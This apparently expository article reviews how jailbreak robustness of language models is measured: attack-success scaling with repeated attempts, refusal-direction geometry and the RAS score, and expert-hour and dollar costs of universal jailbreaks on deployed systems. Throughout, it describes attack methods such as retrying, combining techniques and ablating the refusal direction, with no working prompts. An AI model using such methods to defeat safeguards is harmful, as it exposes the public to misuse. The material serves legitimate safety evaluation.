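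The exponent can also drift somewhat under the Beta model. It is roughly α*N*/(*N* + β) after *N* attempts, so it rises at first and then levels off at α. With β = 20, it reaches 83% of α by 100 attempts and 98% by 1,000. The continued rise to 3,000 attempts is harder to explain this way, unless β is very large.

Biroli also directly compared the forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken after 100 to 10,000 attempts. On the two Qwen chat models, the barrier model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. The barrier model also did better under stricter judging and when Biroli fitted it to half the requests and tested it on the other half.

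This is consistent with the small errors that Feng and colleagues reported, because they measured errors in percentage points. In one of their cases, the true ASR@1000 was 99.97% and the forecast was 99.71%. The forecast was off by only about a quarter of a point, but it put the share of unbroken requests at 0.29% instead of 0.03%, about ten times too high. The Beta model can therefore be good enough for estimating how many requests break within 1,000 attempts and still be poor at estimating how many don't.

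### What the tests of the barrier model support

To forecast the success of 10,000 attempts from 100, Biroli sampled 300 replies to each of the 100 variations. That is 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the attack itself would use. The result supports the shape of the curve, but it doesn't give testers a way to predict the curve from few replies. Feng and colleagues used only 100 replies per request.

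That forecast also doesn't test most of the physics. When an attacker samples one reply per variation, the forecast depends only on each request's average chance of success. Any theory with the same spread of averages across requests would give the same forecast, whether or not it involved barriers.

Other tests bear more directly on the barriers:

- **Repeated replies.** The five parameters reproduced the success rates for every combination of up to 100 variations and 100 replies per variation, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting each of the 400 requests separately, with 800 parameters in all, gave 3.4 points.
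- **Temperature.** Biroli used data from temperature 1 to predict success at four other temperatures. Treating *u* as independent of temperature cut the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5, compared with letting temperature act on both barriers.
- **Activations.** Biroli could predict much of the variation in success from the model's activation just before the reply began. Changing the random noise to lower the predicted barrier raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and raising the barrier cut it to 2.2%. Equally large changes in a random direction had almost no effect.

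Most of these experiments added noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, which requires a copy of the language model. Biroli also tried random changes to the text, as Hughes and colleagues had, and the mathematical model fitted those results well, but only up to 100 variations. The language models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and only two went through the 10,000-attempt test.

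### When the hardest request takes over

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential, with the unbroken share falling by a constant factor with each attempt. Biroli argues that a small set of test requests can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a test has 400 requests and the hardest has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt. Once the other 399 have broken, the expected unbroken share is 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>/400, which halves every 69 attempts. A larger test would probably include harder requests, so the exponential would start later.

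Biroli's data fit this explanation. The curve became exponential sooner in smaller random subsets of the 400 requests. This shows that the pattern can arise this way, but not that it did in Halder and colleagues' data.

The judge's mistakes can also produce an exponential ending. Biroli checked 500 replies from Qwen2.5-3B by hand and estimated that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 replies flagged by the main judge alone were harmful. The main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies to those requests, so even a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to break after about 70 attempts.

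The margin depends on which judge scores the replies. For the same replies from Qwen2.5-3B, the mean effective barrier was 3.07 under the main judge and 6.53 under the stricter one, which correspond to about 22 attempts and almost 700. Under the main judge, all 400 requests succeeded within 10,000 attempts. When Biroli counted an attempt as successful only if both judges agreed, 39 requests never succeeded within that limit.

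Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar problem at a smaller scale. They sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request. The success rate was 100% when they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 50% when they used a model as the judge. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

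### What counts as another attempt

Sending a model 100 queries does not always amount to 100 separate jailbreak attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that an early version of their experiment had sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature 0, and the replies differed only because of tiny variations in how the hardware processed them. Each reply looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers now recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. A low ratio is a warning sign of this mistake, although a filter that always returns the same refusal also produces one.

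When the attempts do differ, testers can calculate ASR@N for smaller budgets without running the attack again. If *k* of *M* stored replies to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of *N* includes at least one is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Suppose 5 of the *M* = 100 replies sampled for a request are harmful. Then 10 attempts, drawn at random from those 100 replies, have a 42% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Averaging this chance over requests for each number of attempts up to *M* shows how the success rate grows with more attempts, without assuming the curve's shape.

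A defense can also add randomness that attackers can exploit by retrying. The defense that Zhang and colleagues tested has the model check the request and answer it in the same reply, so each new attempt also repeats the check. In a later set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the number of requests jailbroken within 100 attempts from 59 to 16 with the defense, but only from 96 to 83 without it. Much of the attack's success against the defended model came from repeating the check until it failed.

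The average success rate per attempt can be a poor guide to the margin. On Gemma-2-9B, a self-checking defense stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate filter stopped 95.6%. Over 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, self-checking let through about 23 harmful replies, spread over 12 requests, while the filter let through about 440, all for just 10 requests. The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defense is better, but self-checking's large lead per attempt gave it no comparable advantage against a persistent attacker.

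### Attackers who do more than repeat

Each of these curves describes one fixed method of attack, in which earlier attempts don't inform later ones. Biroli excludes adaptive attacks from the barrier model, and Feng and colleagues assume independent attempts. An adaptive attacker may therefore need fewer attempts than the curves predict. PAIR, the rewriting attack that Kapoor and colleagues ran, jailbroke Mistral-7B in more than half of its runs with at most ten rewrites.

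Even without adapting, an attacker can reduce the number of attempts by switching to a better method. Using random changes alone, Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts per request to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74% of requests. Adding a second known technique reduced this to 274. Like any result from an attack, both numbers are only upper bounds on the margin.

Testing each technique separately doesn't show what a combination can do. Against the defended Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues broke 3% of requests with 100 random variations and 4.7% with a single attempt at the disguised request. Sending the disguised request 100 times broke 67%. They judged the replies specific enough to be useful in practice for only 24 of those 67 requests, but that is still far more than either technique achieved alone.

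A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one may take a lot of expert time, but the attacker has to do it only once, and the number of attempts per request then hardly matters. In the Beta(0.2, 8) example, breaking 90% of requests by repetition takes about 760,000 attempts on each, compared with one attempt on each using a universal jailbreak that works on 90% of requests.

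## Distance from the refusal direction inside the network

A tester with a copy of the model can look for a narrow safety margin before the model generates any text. Some researchers estimate how firmly the model will refuse a request by measuring where its activations on that request fall along the refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

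### Computing the direction and reading off a position

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models. They recorded the activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, which the chat format adds after the user's text. For a given layer and token, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

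$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h(x)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation for instruction *x*, *H* is the harmful set and *S* is the harmless one. The length of *r* is the distance between the average activations for the two sets. Each combination of layer and token gives a different *r*, so Arditi and colleagues tested them all on 32 more harmful instructions and 32 more harmless ones. They kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

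Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. A request's projection, $\hat r\cdot h(x)$, is how far its activation $h(x)$ extends along that direction. Its cosine is the projection divided by the length of the activation. The cosine is 1 if the activation points in the refusal direction, 0 if it is at right angles to it and −1 if it points the opposite way.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the average activations are (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (4, 0) and $\hat r$ is (1, 0). A request with activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3, halfway between the two averages. Its activation has length 5, so the cosine is 0.6. A request with activation (6, 8) also has a cosine of 0.6, but its projection is 6, which is beyond the harmful average. The two measures can therefore rank the same requests differently.

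### Adding and removing the direction

A difference between averages could be a by-product of reading harmful text and have no effect on the reply. Arditi and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. When they added *r* at one layer, the models refused harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they set the projection on $\hat r$ to zero at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. They concluded that refusal depends on this one direction.

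In a similar test, Li and Liu removed the refusal direction from two Qwen models without adding any text to the requests. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 2% to 11% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The text they had designed to close the refusal–affirmation gap reached 52% on the larger model and 25% on the smaller one. So the text must do more than suppress the direction on the smaller model, and Li and Liu think it also pushes the model towards complying words.

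Removing the direction doesn't always end refusals. Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights of several models so that they could no longer produce the direction, and then sent them 159 harmful requests. The edited Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without a system prompt, but to 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The edited Qwen-7B complied with more than 70% either way.

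These experiments are good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but they don't measure a safety margin. Setting a projection to zero removes all of it, so the result doesn't show how small a shift would have been enough to make the model comply.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They searched for vectors that produce refusals when added and harmful answers when removed, while leaving replies to harmless requests unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such vectors (all mixtures of a few basis vectors with no negative weights) with up to five dimensions. The vectors worked less reliably in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models.

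Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles to each other can still interact. When they took a refusal direction at right angles to the difference between averages and removed one of the two, the activations in later layers also had less of the other, because each layer transforms its input non-linearly. They still found several directions that affected refusal when they required that removing one leave the other unchanged at every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these together raised the attack success rate further, and removing four or more raised it above the rate for the standard direction.

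Having more refusal directions doesn't necessarily protect a model better. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that removing the standard direction alone sharply raised the success rate in all four models they tested, so the other directions evidently didn't work as backups. They also found that all six kinds of jailbreak they tested lowered the cosine, by up to 83%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a similar drop.

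The standard direction may also combine recognizing harm with deciding to refuse. It is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, which differ in content as well as in whether the model refuses them. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate representations of the two. A model's activation could therefore point along the "refusal" direction even when the model recognizes a request as harmful and answers it anyway.

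### The Refusal Alignment Score

Huang and colleagues nonetheless turned position along the direction into a safety score for modified versions of a model. Developers publish many such variants of freely downloadable models, and testing each one means generating and judging hundreds of replies. The Refusal Alignment Score (RAS) needs only the activations from reading 22 prompts. Its calculation has five stages:

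1. **Find the directions.** Take the developer's official chat model as the reference. Subtract its average activation on 11 harmless prompts from its average on 11 harmful ones, at the last token of the prompt. Do this for every layer.
2. **Choose the layers.** By hand, pick a run of consecutive layers where the reference model's cosines for harmful and harmless prompts are far apart. Huang and colleagues chose layers 22–30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 27–29 for Gemma-3-4B and 22–26 for Qwen2.5-7B.
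3. **Score some known models.** Take variants whose attack success rates are already known. Average each one's cosines with the reference directions over the chosen layers, once for the 11 harmful prompts and once for 11 versions of them framed as jailbreaks. The raw score *s* is the mean of these two averages.
4. **Calibrate.** Use the known success rates to convert a drop in *s* into a score from 0 to 100.
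5. **Score new variants.** Run the 22 harmful and jailbreak prompts through a new variant and apply the same conversion. The variant writes no replies.

The conversion in the fourth stage is

$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{100}{1+\exp\left[5\left(\gamma\,\dfrac{s_{\mathrm{ref}}-s}{b}-0.75\right)\right]}$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's raw score, and *b* is the median drop among known variants with a success rate of at least 80%. A drop of size *b* is typical of a model that has lost most of its refusals. The factor γ adjusts for the model family. For each known variant that got worse, Huang and colleagues divided the rise in its success rate by its drop, measured in units of *b*. They took the family's median ratio, divided it by the median across families, and set γ halfway between the result and 1. This gave 1.27 for Gemma, 1.00 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama, so a Gemma model loses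 more points for the same relative drop.

For example, Huang and colleagues gradually weakened the refusal direction in Llama's weights. After eight steps, *s* had fallen from 0.238 to −0.116, a drop of 0.354. Dividing the drop by *b* = 0.378 and multiplying by γ gives 0.910, which the formula converts to a score of 31. Over the same eight steps, the model's success rate rose from 10.6% to 81.5%.

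The scores depend on the choice of the constants 5 and 0.75. Other values that Huang and colleagues tried moved the scores by up to 20 points on average but didn't change their order. Every reference model scores 97.7 because its drop is zero by definition, even though the three references had success rates between 10.6% and 23.6%. A score of 31 therefore doesn't mean that the model refuses 31% of harmful requests.

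### The test on 18 variants

Huang and colleagues tested the score on six new variants from each family. They compared it with the share of harmful requests that, according to a judge model, did not produce a harmful answer under greedy decoding. The Pearson correlation measures how close the results are to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings of the variants agree.

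| Family | Pearson | Spearman (95% interval) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.926 | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma | 0.994 | 0.771 (0.00 to 1.00) | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen | 0.952 | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| All 18 | 0.934 | 0.851 (0.64 to 0.94) | 127 of 153 (83%) |

The overall correlation is strong, but some of these variants made the task easy. Judging by their names, three of the six Gemma variants had gone through a process that deliberately weakens refusals, often by removing the direction that the score measures. Nine of the 15 Gemma pairs contain one of these and one ordinary variant. A score that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would get those nine pairs right and, on average, half of the other six, for a total of 12. The actual score also got 12 right. The near-perfect Pearson correlation is consistent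 with this, since two well-separated clusters always lie close to a straight line.

The Llama and Qwen results are better than this kind of sorting would produce, but six models per family are too few for a reliable ranking. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a single model's average position on a refusal-related axis also tracks its attack success rate across operating conditions, but doesn't claim that the position is the cause.

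The score seems to depend little on which prompts define the direction. Five different sets of prompts gave Llama directions with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.94. The prompts used for scoring matter more. The official Llama model averaged 0.28 on the 11 harmful prompts in the main test and 0.37 on a pool of 200. That difference is about five times the standard deviation of the average score across random sets of 11 prompts from the pool. Using the same prompts for every variant should cancel much of this effect, but scores based on different prompts aren't comparable.

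The score's main advantage is speed. Scoring five Gemma variants took six and a half minutes, compared with almost nine hours for generating and judging replies. For Llama, scoring took 15 minutes instead of 48. These times exclude the time spent choosing layers and measuring the success rates of the reference and the known variants. Llama needed eight of these measurements, so if each took as long as a normal test, the method would start saving time only at about the eleventh new variant.

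### The same position with different behavior

Position can be badly misleading, as some of the known variants show. The table compares five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with scores calculated from the formula and the published calibration values.

| Version | Cosine, harmful prompts | Cosine, jailbreak prompts | RAS | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official model | 0.283 | 0.193 | 98 | 10.6% |
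| Direction weakened, 4 steps | 0.051 | −0.047 | 67 | 44.8% |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.064 | −0.057 | 68 | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored | −0.074 | −0.131 | 35 | 63.3% |
| Direction weakened, 8 steps | −0.090 | −0.143 | 31 | 81.5% |

Lexi-Uncensored-V2, a variant modified to refuse less, has a positive cosine on harmful prompts but answered 94% of harmful requests. Its position is almost the same as the official model's after four weakening steps, though that model answered less than half. Lexi also scores far better than Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored, which gave fewer harmful answers. Lexi was used for calibration, so it isn't among the 18 test models and didn't lower the reported correlations.

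The opposite error occurs too. A Gemma variant trained on another model's reasoning had a lower cosine on harmful prompts than the official Gemma model (−0.026 against 0.037), but its success rate was also lower (7.6% against 23.0%). One of the 18 test models, a Llama variant for role-play, scored much higher than its behavior justified.

Lexi may still recognize harmful requests without refusing them, which would fit the distinction that Zhao and colleagues drew. Huang and colleagues list this among several possible reasons for such mismatches, along with judge errors and differences between the prompts, but they can't tell from their data which reasons apply. They recommend using the score to decide which variants to test more closely, but a tester who examined only the lowest-scoring variants could miss a model like Lexi, which answers nearly everything.

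### A boundary that surrounds harmful requests

The score measures safety by how far a model's activations lie in one direction. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue for a different shape. They collected activations from Vicuna-7B for 32,507 prompts, of which 20,000 were harmless, 8,556 were harmful and the rest were jailbreaks of seven kinds. They then drew maps of the activations that preserved the distances between them as closely as possible.

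In most layers, the harmful and harmless prompts overlapped too much for a straight line to separate them. Earlier studies had found such a line, but with only about 100 prompts of each type. The harmful prompts formed a cluster, and the jailbreaks mostly lay outside it, in regions of their own. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the boundary as closed, surrounding the harmful cluster, so a jailbreak can leave the cluster on any side.

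To estimate how far away this boundary is, Gao and colleagues shifted the activations of harmful prompts by a distance *r* in a random direction and recorded the refusal rate. They call the value of *r* at which the rate falls fastest the "most vulnerable distance". In the first layer, the rate dropped sharply when *r* was between 10 and 20. The most vulnerable distance was greater in deeper layers, so they concluded that the safe region is larger there.

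That conclusion is doubtful because Gao and colleagues measured *r* in absolute units. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so activations usually get longer with depth. A shift of 20 may therefore be large in the first layer and small in the last. Random shifts overstate the distance here too. Gao and colleagues also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a break, so nonsensical replies may account for part of the drop.

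Even when one shift ends a refusal, a larger shift may not. For one request, the model refused after a shift of 5, complied at 30, refused again at 80 and complied at 100. Such a request still has a smallest shift that ends the refusal.

Gao and colleagues also built a defense that pulls extreme activation values back towards the average. With it, all the jailbreak activations fell inside a ball that covers 80% of the activations from harmful requests. Refusals rose from 4% to 100% on Vicuna-7B for one gradient-based attack, but only from 6% to 44% for an attack that evolves readable prompts. An activation can therefore be in the region typical of refused requests and still lead to an answer.

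### Whether position is a distance

Position along the refusal direction would be a true distance under strict conditions. The boundary would have to be flat and at right angles to the direction, and the tester would have to know where it lies. If the model refuses whenever the projection is above some threshold *t*, the margin in that layer is

$$\hat r\cdot h(x)-t$$

Neither the difference between averages nor the cosine determines the threshold *t*. In the two-number example, the real threshold could be 1.5 or 4.5, even though the halfway point of 3 is a natural guess. A request with a projection of 5 would have a margin of 3.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

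The cosine makes the problem worse because it ignores length. If the refusal direction is the first axis, the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine, but with a threshold of 2 their margins are 1 and 4. RAS also averages cosines over several layers, each with its own direction and typical length. The average isn't the position of any single point, so it can't be a distance from any point.

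A variant's cosine can also change when its margin hasn't. Suppose further training moves every activation by −2 along the refusal direction. The harmful average falls from 5 to 3 and the harmless average from 1 to −1, so the gap between them stays at 4. If the threshold moves with them, the model refuses exactly as it did before. RAS would still fall, because it scores new variants only on harmful prompts and so can't detect that the harmless ones have shifted too. This might explain why one Gemma variant looked less safe than the official model but behaved better, though nobody has tested it.

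Even if the threshold is known, the refusal direction may not be the shortest route to compliance. If it is 60 degrees away from the shortest route to a flat boundary, a shift along it has to be twice as long to reach that boundary. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found make it likely that other routes exist, and people who can only write prompts can use some of them. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for added text that would both elicit compliance and suppress one of their independent directions, and this text jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

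The smallest shift along the refusal direction needed to end a refusal would give an upper bound on the margin in one layer. But finding it would require the model to write a reply for each shift tried, so this measurement would be slower than RAS.

The bound would also apply only to the direction tested, and developers can train models so that refusal doesn't depend on any single direction. Coalson and Hong repeatedly found a refusal direction, disabled it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. The resulting models had an average attack success rate of 1.6% across six kinds of jailbreak. Such a model could still refuse even if an activation lost its whole projection on the original direction.

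## Expert hours and dollars needed to break a deployed system

A commercial chatbot combines a language model with other programs that screen the requests, the replies and sometimes the model's hidden reasoning. The company can also ban accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Because a filter can block a harmful reply from the model, testing the model alone doesn't measure the product's safety margin. The number of attempts is also less informative, because the attacker loses time and money with each ban. Testers therefore measure how much work a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak for the whole system.

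The time and money needed to break a deployed system depend on the conditions of the test. Someone with a copy of the weights can switch off filters that someone using a chat window has to get past. Testers who already know an attack that worked on an earlier model have a head start. The requests matter too, because companies defend some topics better than others. Success could mean getting one harmful answer, or finding a technique that works on most of a long list of requests.

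### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurements are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than 7 hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long.

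In both cases, success meant getting the model to comply with a high share of the requests. The Institute says its universal jailbreaks generally extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

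The expert broke the first system in ten minutes using an attack that was already public. That time excludes the work of inventing the attack, but a real attacker could have skipped that work too. The second system required a new attack. Finding a new attack on the first system might also have taken hours, in which case the underlying defenses improved by less than a factor of 40.

The Institute gives one time per system, and search times depend partly on luck. Suppose an expert's chance of succeeding in the next hour stays the same however long the search has lasted. A single success after seven hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 2 to 280 hours. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the systems, because if both had the same average, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. But the true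 ratio of the averages could be far from 40. The UK government described the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which sounds more general than a comparison of two systems.

The testers also get better with practice. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) said the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. The second system therefore probably faced a stronger attacker than the first, so an attacker of constant skill might have needed even more additional time. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer.

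### Different margins for the same model

The time also varies with the request. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies often build filters for one kind of misuse, and these do little against other kinds. Even within a well-defended category, the Institute found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

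The time needed also varies by provider. Davies said some recent models took around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to break because an attacker can cheaply remove the trained refusals and run the model without filters. According to the summary published with the talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, though Davies gave no figure in the talk itself.

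More capable models might be harder to trick because they may better understand what an attacker is trying to do. The Institute checked this with data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, comparing each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. More capable models did slightly better (correlation of about 0.31), and differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes the large improvements to companies' spending on defenses. The competition data are consistent with that, but they measure how often attacks succeeded, not how long experts took to find them.

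F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, reported a similar pattern in July. The latest flagship models' average performance ranged from roughly 38% to 53%, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In 2026, the Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-5.5 for malicious hacking. The Decoder reported that the testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns.

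Six hours is similar to the time needed to break the better-defended system in the biology comparison, so strong safeguards are evidently no longer limited to biology. But the requests, the model and possibly the testers were different, so the two times don't show which system was safer. The six-hour figure also predates several updates to OpenAI's safeguards, and the Institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

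### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measured the margin in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), it tested four flagship systems with the same attacks in June and July 2026. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

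The test used 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues narrowed them down in three stages:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per area, and keep it for that area if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests in the area, again keeping those that work on at least half.
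3. Run the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination that works on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak for that area.

| System | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
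| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker systems. On Grok, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The random search was still a good guide to where each system was weak, since the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of system and area (two systems, five areas).

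A newer version isn't always better defended. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### How the dollar figures work

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on one idea are less useful than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first success:

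$$\text{Cost}=\bar c\,\left[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\right]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker first tries each combination on eight requests, and a share $\bar s$ of the combinations does well enough to go on to a full test on 103. With 103 requests, a technique with a true success rate of 75% would pass by luck about 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 85% would pass about 80%. The middle fraction is the number of combinations, |*V*|, divided by the sum of their chances *w* of passing both tests. The last fraction raises the cost when the successful combinations resemble one another.

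Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and a tenth of the combinations reach the full test. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. If one combination in 50 is universal, the search costs about $44. If only half of the successes count as distinct because they overlap, the cost doubles to about $88.

By this method, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206 and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where no combination was universal on either system. An attacker who skips the eight-request screen pays more, up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that both systems broke for under $300. The simple averages are below that figure, but the second method's estimates for Gemini are above it.

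The method can change which area looks weakest. The launch post puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber area at $24, the lowest of any area. The second method puts it at $206, the highest of the four prices it found, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas. The post also says that the $58 attack extracted harmful information in every area, but a jailbreak counted if it worked in just one area, and none worked in biology on Grok 4.5.

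Timm and colleagues caution that their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their toolkit. The figures cover the price of querying the models, but not the expert's pay or the months of work that building such a toolkit might take. They are more useful for ranking the systems than as market prices. Grok remained cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting the researchers tried.

### What it means that a system held

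Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 combinations worked on at least 75% of the requests in any area. A jailbreak that worked on 70% wouldn't have counted, nor would one that worked on only a few very dangerous requests. So the result is compatible with *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, in which 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 succeeded.

Timm and colleagues report a cost of more than $14,200 for these two systems. This figure is a statistical lower bound, not a spending limit at which they stopped. By the rule of three, if none of *n* random trials succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, at most about three combinations in 1,000 are likely to be universal, so an attacker drawing at random would need to try at least 333 on average.

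Timm and colleagues give a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. They overstate this result when they say that an attacker would have to spend at least that amount. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, for example, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tried.

The $14,200 bound also seems to be a general ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each system. It is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula uses each model's own prices. Dropping the eight-request screen raised Grok's median cost across the five areas from $164 to $925 but left the ceiling unchanged. The ceiling is about 245 times Grok's $58 average and about 87 times its $164 median from the second method. Grok is far cheaper to break by either comparison, but the "hundredfold" difference that FAR.AI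 reports is approximate.

Errors by the automated judge may hide some universal jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe replies and missed 23.6% of successful attacks. A technique with a true success rate of 90% would score about 69% on average, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a technique that always worked might score only 67%. Since ten combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3, the judge presumably misses fewer of the detailed answers that the best jailbreaks produce. But the missed successes still weaken the finding that none of the four systems in the table had a universal jailbreak in biology. They matter less for the difference between the strong and weak systems, because human reviewers found no successful attacks among 200 replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

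The largest gap in the test is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks. They considered these too expensive to run at that scale, but say they can be particularly effective on the most robust systems. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal on GPT-5.5 either, yet the Institute's experts had needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on it. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference, but an expert may still be able to break a system within a day even if it resists a fixed set of attacks.

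FAR.AI plans to add new models to the leaderboard as they come out. The published results cover the versions available in June and July 2026.

### From hours to a claim about risk

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm it might cause, which a figure like seven hours of expert work doesn't measure. One way to connect expert hours to harm is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one for an AI assistant, in which the company has to show that the expected large-scale harm stays below a set threshold with the safeguards in place.

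Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, then tries to get the model to answer them. For each red team member, the company plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. It adjusts these curves for safeguards it tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend.

A curve of answers obtained against expert hours spent gives more information than the time to the first success. If a system has a universal jailbreak, the curve stays flat while the expert searches for it and then climbs steeply. If every request needs its own jailbreak, the curve rises slowly throughout. Two such systems might both first break after seven hours, but someone who needs 50 answers would get them much sooner from the one with the universal jailbreak.

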